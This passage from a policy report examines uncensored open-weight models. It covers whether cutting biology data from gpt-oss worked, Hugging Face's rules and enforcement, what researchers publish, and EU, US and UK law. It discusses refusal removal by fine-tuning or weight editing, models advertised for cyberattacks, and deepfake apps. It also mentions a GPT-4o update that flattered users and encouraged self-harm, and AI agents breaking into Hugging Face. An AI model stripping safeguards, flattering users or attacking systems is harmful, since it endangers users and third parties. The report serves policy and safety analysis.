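By contrast, the only evidence here from a large model in public use suggests that reducing biology data had little effect. Wallace and colleagues report that when OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets and filtered out some hazardous material. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. The two models performed about equally well on the same biology tests.

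They conclude that reducing the data did not easily improve safety, but that the result may also mean an adversary couldn't quickly improve gpt-oss by training it on more biology. Both interpretations are consistent with the model lacking very little biology knowledge.

This need not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving is much weaker than removal. Suppose a fact appears in five documents and a developer drops half of all documents at random. The chance that all five disappear is

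$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 3\%$$

Well-known facts appear in far more than five places, so almost all of them would survive. Only facts written down once or twice would often vanish.

In an experiment that comes close to testing this, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data by subject, so their filter missed the unlabelled half of the documents it was meant to remove. The filtered model still learned the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. A filter that misses half of its target evidently achieves little, and OpenAI's reduction may have failed for the same reason.

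The tests may also have been poor at detecting missing facts, because several of them reward reasoning about an experiment, which a model can learn from other sciences. Besides the amount of biology in their training data, o4-mini and gpt-oss differ in ways that OpenAI hasn't described. If gpt-oss was better at scientific reasoning, that could have hidden a real loss of knowledge.

Repetition is the most convincing explanation, because it has some experimental support and doesn't depend on unknown differences between the models. Testing it properly would mean training a second gpt-oss in the same way on the full biology data, which would cost perhaps $4 million. The *Deep Ignorance* team could afford to train matching pairs because its models were much smaller, and a $476,000 contract covered all of the pretraining.

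## Controls on datasets and models by hosts, researchers and law

Developers can filter training data only before they release a model. Afterwards, anyone who wants to limit uncensored models has to act on the datasets, the altered copies or the people who use them. Different people control each of these:

| Point of control | Who decides | What it could stop | What it would miss | Legitimate work it burdens |
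|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a dataset | The people who made it | Spread of expert material that is hard to replace | Data that others can rebuild, and methods that need no answers | Replication, and building filters and safeguards |
| Hosting a dataset | The website | Easy access for beginners | Private copies and other sites | Safety research, and ordinary training on chat data |
| Hosting a model | The website | Easy downloads of finished uncensored models | Re-uploads, other sites and models that people alter at home | Security testing, fiction, and research on altered models |
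| Releasing the original weights | The developer, within the law | Every later alteration of that model by outsiders | Models that are already public, and developers elsewhere | Almost everything people do with open weights |
| Use | Companies that run models for customers, police and courts | Misuse by people they can identify | Private use on home computers | Honest customers who must prove who they are |

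Withholding a model's weights prevents the most misuse, but a developer can't take them back after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss models, which was getting over 3 million downloads a month. One compromise is staged release, where the developer first gives limited access, watches for unexpected uses and then decides whether to publish the weights.

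A website can remove a model at any time, but users may already have copies. In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. The announcement gave users time to save the models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they organised an archiving effort and uploaded the models to Hugging Face.

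Those files were small, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so few people can keep a copy and fewer can afford to serve it to others. Removal by a host should therefore matter most for the largest models, which are also the most capable, and least for datasets of a hundred examples.

### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored models and about 98% of the datasets that the census found named by the models' makers. It applies the same content policy to both because its *Terms of Service* define content to include data, code and software.

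Hugging Face prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. It also prohibits sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, and the disclosure of private information, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*.

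Before publishing anything, uploaders must also take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. ConductAtlas files this clause under a heading about Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. Hugging Face can remove content or close accounts for violations.

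Most of these rules depend on what content is for or what it contains. A dataset of harmful answers full of working malware would clearly break them, while a dataset filtered to remove refusals probably wouldn't. A model that lacks refusals is a borderline case, because it can write malicious code but its maker may not have designed it for that.

Hugging Face's terms let it remove any content at its own discretion, according to ConductAtlas. But in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company made consent its core value and said it would encourage users to settle disputes among themselves, "intervening only when necessary".

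A milder measure is the "Not For All Audiences" tag, which warns visitors about sensitive content but doesn't stop downloads. The 2025 census found it on 16.5% of the uncensored models, or about 1,900, while 3,446 model cards mentioned sexual role-play. Even if every tagged model were among those 3,446, at least 44% of the role-play models would have had no tag.

Hugging Face also works with a security company that scans uploaded models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The scans protect people who download models from files that could attack their computers, but they don't test whether a model will write code to attack other people's computers.

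### How Hugging Face enforced them in 2025 and 2026

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker openly advertised it for offensive cyber operations. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that the same uploader's other unrestricted models stayed up, including one said to refuse only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another developer's version of GLM-5.3, which was claimed to have passed tests at producing ransomware and programs that record keystrokes, also stayed up.

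The company seems to have acted on how the uploader described the model. That is easy to evade, since an uploader can delete a sentence from the model card and publish the same weights again. But there is a reason to look at stated purpose, which is that defenders and attackers can use the same model. Hugging Face could test behaviour instead. Using the census's estimate of ten minutes to install a model, one machine could install all 6,500 models that carried the three labels in July in

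$$6{,}500 \times 10 \text{ minutes} \approx 45 \text{ days}$$

Asking each one 50 questions would take longer, but a company with Hugging Face's resources could manage it. It would be harder to deal with makers who stopped using the labels, as they would, because testing every model on the site would cost far more. Huang said the site had more than 3 million models in the announcement of Nvidia's purchase.

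Experts disagree about whether Hugging Face should remove more. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist, told reporters that free distribution carries obvious risks, but that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, wants a middle option that lets people customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards. That would help users who mainly want fewer mistaken refusals.

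Image generators, where the rules are clearer, provide more evidence about enforcement. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found more than a dozen tools from one user for making fake nude pictures of political figures. Hugging Face had removed some of the tools that reporters found in similar investigations in 2025, but most of the users responsible still had accounts and many other tools remained.

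Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes an audit by AI Forensics, a European non-profit. In June 2026 its researchers asked nine of Hugging Face's most popular image-editing apps to undress a computer-generated woman, and seven did. Only 3% of the apps in the audit checked what they produced. The researchers also put up their own app, which collected requests without making images. It received 1,081 submissions within a week, 73% of them sexual, although nothing marked it as an adult service.

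Hugging Face explicitly bans non-consensual sexual images, but it left journalists and researchers to do most of the work of finding the tools that make them. A new ban on uncensored text models or their datasets would probably have little effect without more staff or automated checks to enforce it. Text models are also harder to judge than deepfake tools, which a reviewer can often recognise from the file name alone.

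### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face on 3 September 2026 for $12.93 billion. There is no sign that the content policy has changed since. ConductAtlas recorded the same text, dated 10 April 2025, up to its last capture on 21 October 2026. (One of its pages gives 11 May 2026 as the policy's last update, but that is the day ConductAtlas began tracking it.)

The GLM-5.3 version was removed a month after the agreement, and some users suspected the two were connected. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* cites a security publication that found no evidence of a connection. The older policy already covered a model advertised for use in attacks.

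It is too early to judge what Nvidia will do as the owner of Hugging Face, because the sale isn't complete. The companies expect it to close in the first half of 2027, and Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* reports that the US Justice Department is asking how it would affect competition. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, has since resigned, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). Even if Nvidia keeps his promise, it could moderate the site more strictly, because a site open to every developer can still remove some altered models.

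Rumours about the sale have led bloggers to urge people to download the models they care about, including compressed copies and models too large for their current computers. Each download makes any later removal of that model less effective.

### What researchers publish and what they keep back

Researchers who study refusal removal have made different choices about releasing material that others could misuse. OpenAI did not release its altered gpt-oss. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its filtered models but not the documents its filter had removed, and the biology papers it used to attack the models are available only on application. Sokhansanj published his search code, and Dombrowski and colleagues published the software they used for their measurements.

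The best argument for publishing is that it lets others find mistakes. Qi and colleagues, and later Hossain and colleagues, could expose weak defences because the inventors had published the protected weights. If the inventors had released only their papers, developers might still be relying on safeguards that don't work. Defenders also need harmful requests and answers to train filters, and damaged models to test repairs.

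The case for withholding a dataset or model depends on how much it would help an adversary. A hundred ordinary cooperative training examples add little to what is already public. Publishing the altered gpt-oss would have helped more, because anyone could have used it without OpenAI's training methods or specialist data. Its estimated lead over other open models in biology was small, but if that estimate was too low, the release could not have been undone.

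OpenAI let outsiders check some results without publishing the weights by having SecureBio run its own biology tests on the altered model. This protects the material better than sharing it with approved applicants, who can pass on the files. It also gives the developer more control over its critics, because the developer chooses who can test the model.

Application forms may also make access harder for honest independent researchers, because a reviewer can verify a university job more easily than trustworthiness. For the biology papers, the form mainly adds work for an adversary, who would have to find and select the published papers again.

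A dataset that is safe to publish now could become unsafe as models get stronger. Laboratory advice might do little for a 7-billion-parameter model but much more for one that can plan and search for itself. Researchers can't limit a published dataset to the models that existed when they assessed it, so they have to consider later ones too.

### European law

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires providers of general-purpose AI models, usually the developers, to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use.

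That exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to conduct adversarial testing, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not prohibit these providers from publishing the weights.

Gpt-oss probably falls below this threshold. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours for the larger version. At 10¹⁵ calculations a second, about the chip's rated maximum at 16-bit precision, the training would have taken

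$$2.1 \text{ million} \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{24} \text{ calculations}$$

In practice, training hardware runs well below its rated maximum. The European Commission can designate smaller models individually, but the presumption alone would not have required OpenAI to do the adversarial testing it did voluntarily.

People who alter a model can also become providers. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggests that this happens when the alteration takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. The guidelines treat 10²³ calculations as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model, so the lowest threshold for an alteration would be about

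$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 10^{23} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ calculations}$$

The harmful training run that would cost about $2 needs 3.9 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations, roughly 85,000 times less than the threshold. The run that taught biology to a filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* used about 2,500 times less than the threshold. Editing weights directly involves hardly any training. A rule based on computing is a sensible way to find companies that have in effect built a new model, but it misses almost everyone who makes an uncensored one.

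The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and hosts can become liable if they know about such content and leave it up. They don't have to search everything that users upload. A model without refusals isn't illegal in itself, so the Act mainly affects datasets and images that break another law.

### American proposals

US lawmakers and officials have paid more attention to open weights since April 2026, but mostly through demonstrations and discussions of possible measures. Late that month, researchers from a government-supported counterterrorism centre demonstrated directly edited models to members of the House of Representatives, according to Michigan Public. Representative Andy Ogles called it frightening how readily available such software was. Such a demonstration can show that edited models answer, but not how much their answers would help a terrorist.

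In July, attention turned to Chinese models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the US government could pressure companies to avoid them on security grounds without banning them. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to an export-control list. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony a Chinese open source GLM-5.2 AI model* reports that White House officials said any decision would come from the administration. These are press accounts of options, and an official rule might be quite different.

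Restrictions on Chinese models would affect a large part of the supply, since Qwen models alone made up about a third of the newer repositories in Sokhansanj's study. But people could turn to Llama, Gemma or gpt-oss, and existing copies of Chinese models would still work. The restrictions would also affect companies that use the unaltered models for ordinary business.

The industry is divided over government limits on open weights. In July, 25 companies including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face signed a letter asking the government to avoid undue limits, arguing that open models widen access, encourage competition and give businesses more control. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open source competition".

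That month, AI agents built on an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and defenders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to contain the attack. The incident supports the case for open weights because it is good evidence that defenders benefit from capable models they can run themselves. The case for uncensored models also requires evidence that the defenders couldn't have done the work with an unaltered one. An analyst quoted by TechRadar drew the narrower lesson that companies should refine their access controls and keep the safeguards.

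California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers of such models must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents. The law applies to both open and closed models and doesn't stop developers from releasing weights. Its threshold is ten times the EU's and excludes most of the small models that people run at home.

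### Offences that cover content and tools

Criminal law can apply to some datasets and models that AI regulation does not cover. Whether it applies usually depends on the material's contents or its maker's intent.

Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Some datasets of harmful answers could contain such information. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make or supply an article intending it to be used for hacking, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. An article can be a program or electronic data, so a model altered to remove refusals could qualify. Prosecutors would have to prove the supplier's intent or belief, which is easier when the supplier advertises the model for attacks than when the model card mentions research.

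Lawmakers have gone further with sexual images. Sharing non-consensual sexual imagery is illegal in both Britain and the United States, and the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires covered websites to remove reported images within 48 hours. Transformer found that neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools for making such images, like those on Hugging Face, although Britain had passed legislation for one.

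The British government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill applies a test of purpose, covering tools made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse. This describes many small add-ons for image generators, but it poorly fits a general text model whose maker removed all refusals at once, even if some people use the model for abusive role-play.

The EU will also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). AI Forensics had the planned EU ban on apps that generate such material in mind when it audited Hugging Face.

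These offences do not cover most uncensored models or much of the legitimate work on them. But researchers who collect abusive or terrorist material to build safeguards can break the same laws. They may need explicit permission or a clear legal defence before they start, because good intentions are not always enough.

### Is it worth restricting datasets?

The case for restrictions is strongest for expert material. A collection that teaches difficult practical skills in a dangerous field could take specialists years to assemble, and anyone who obtained it could use it with every later model. Few people need it for legitimate work, so checking applicants for access is manageable. If its creators never publish it, there may be no copies for others to share.

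Restrictions could also slow beginners. Someone with a little technical knowledge may use whatever dataset appears at the top of a search, and give up if there isn't one. A host can remove the dataset with almost no effort. This argument was stronger when training was the usual way to remove refusals. Now a beginner can instead run an automated editing tool or download a finished model.

Some datasets deserve removal regardless of their effect on refusals. The census includes harmful-answer datasets that came from forums and chat services. If the conversations are private or identify someone, publishing them can hurt the people who wrote them, and Hugging Face's rules on consent and privacy already give it grounds to act.

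The strongest argument against wider restrictions is that people can restore or rebuild most datasets, or use methods that need no written answers. A host that wanted to reduce access quickly would achieve more by restricting the five accounts responsible for most downloads than by restricting hundreds of small datasets, though those accounts could move to another site.

Removing edited models from hosting sites would meet resistance. The developer of one automated editing tool told NPR that he is working to keep it available if Hugging Face and similar sites remove such models. He believes restricting them would leave unrestricted AI to the powerful. Hosts could still make uncensored models less convenient to find, which may matter a good deal to casual users.

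Broad rules on data would burden many people who have nothing to do with uncensored models. The most widely used dataset in the census was ordinary conversation with the refusals filtered out, and companies may want such data to train an assistant that doesn't decline routine questions. A ban on harmful questions and answers would be narrower, but it would take away material that researchers use to test safeguards and teach models what to refuse. A rule limited to expert instruction in a few dangerous fields would avoid most of these problems, but specialists would have to judge individual datasets, because a keyword search can't distinguish a useful laboratory manual from a biology textbook.
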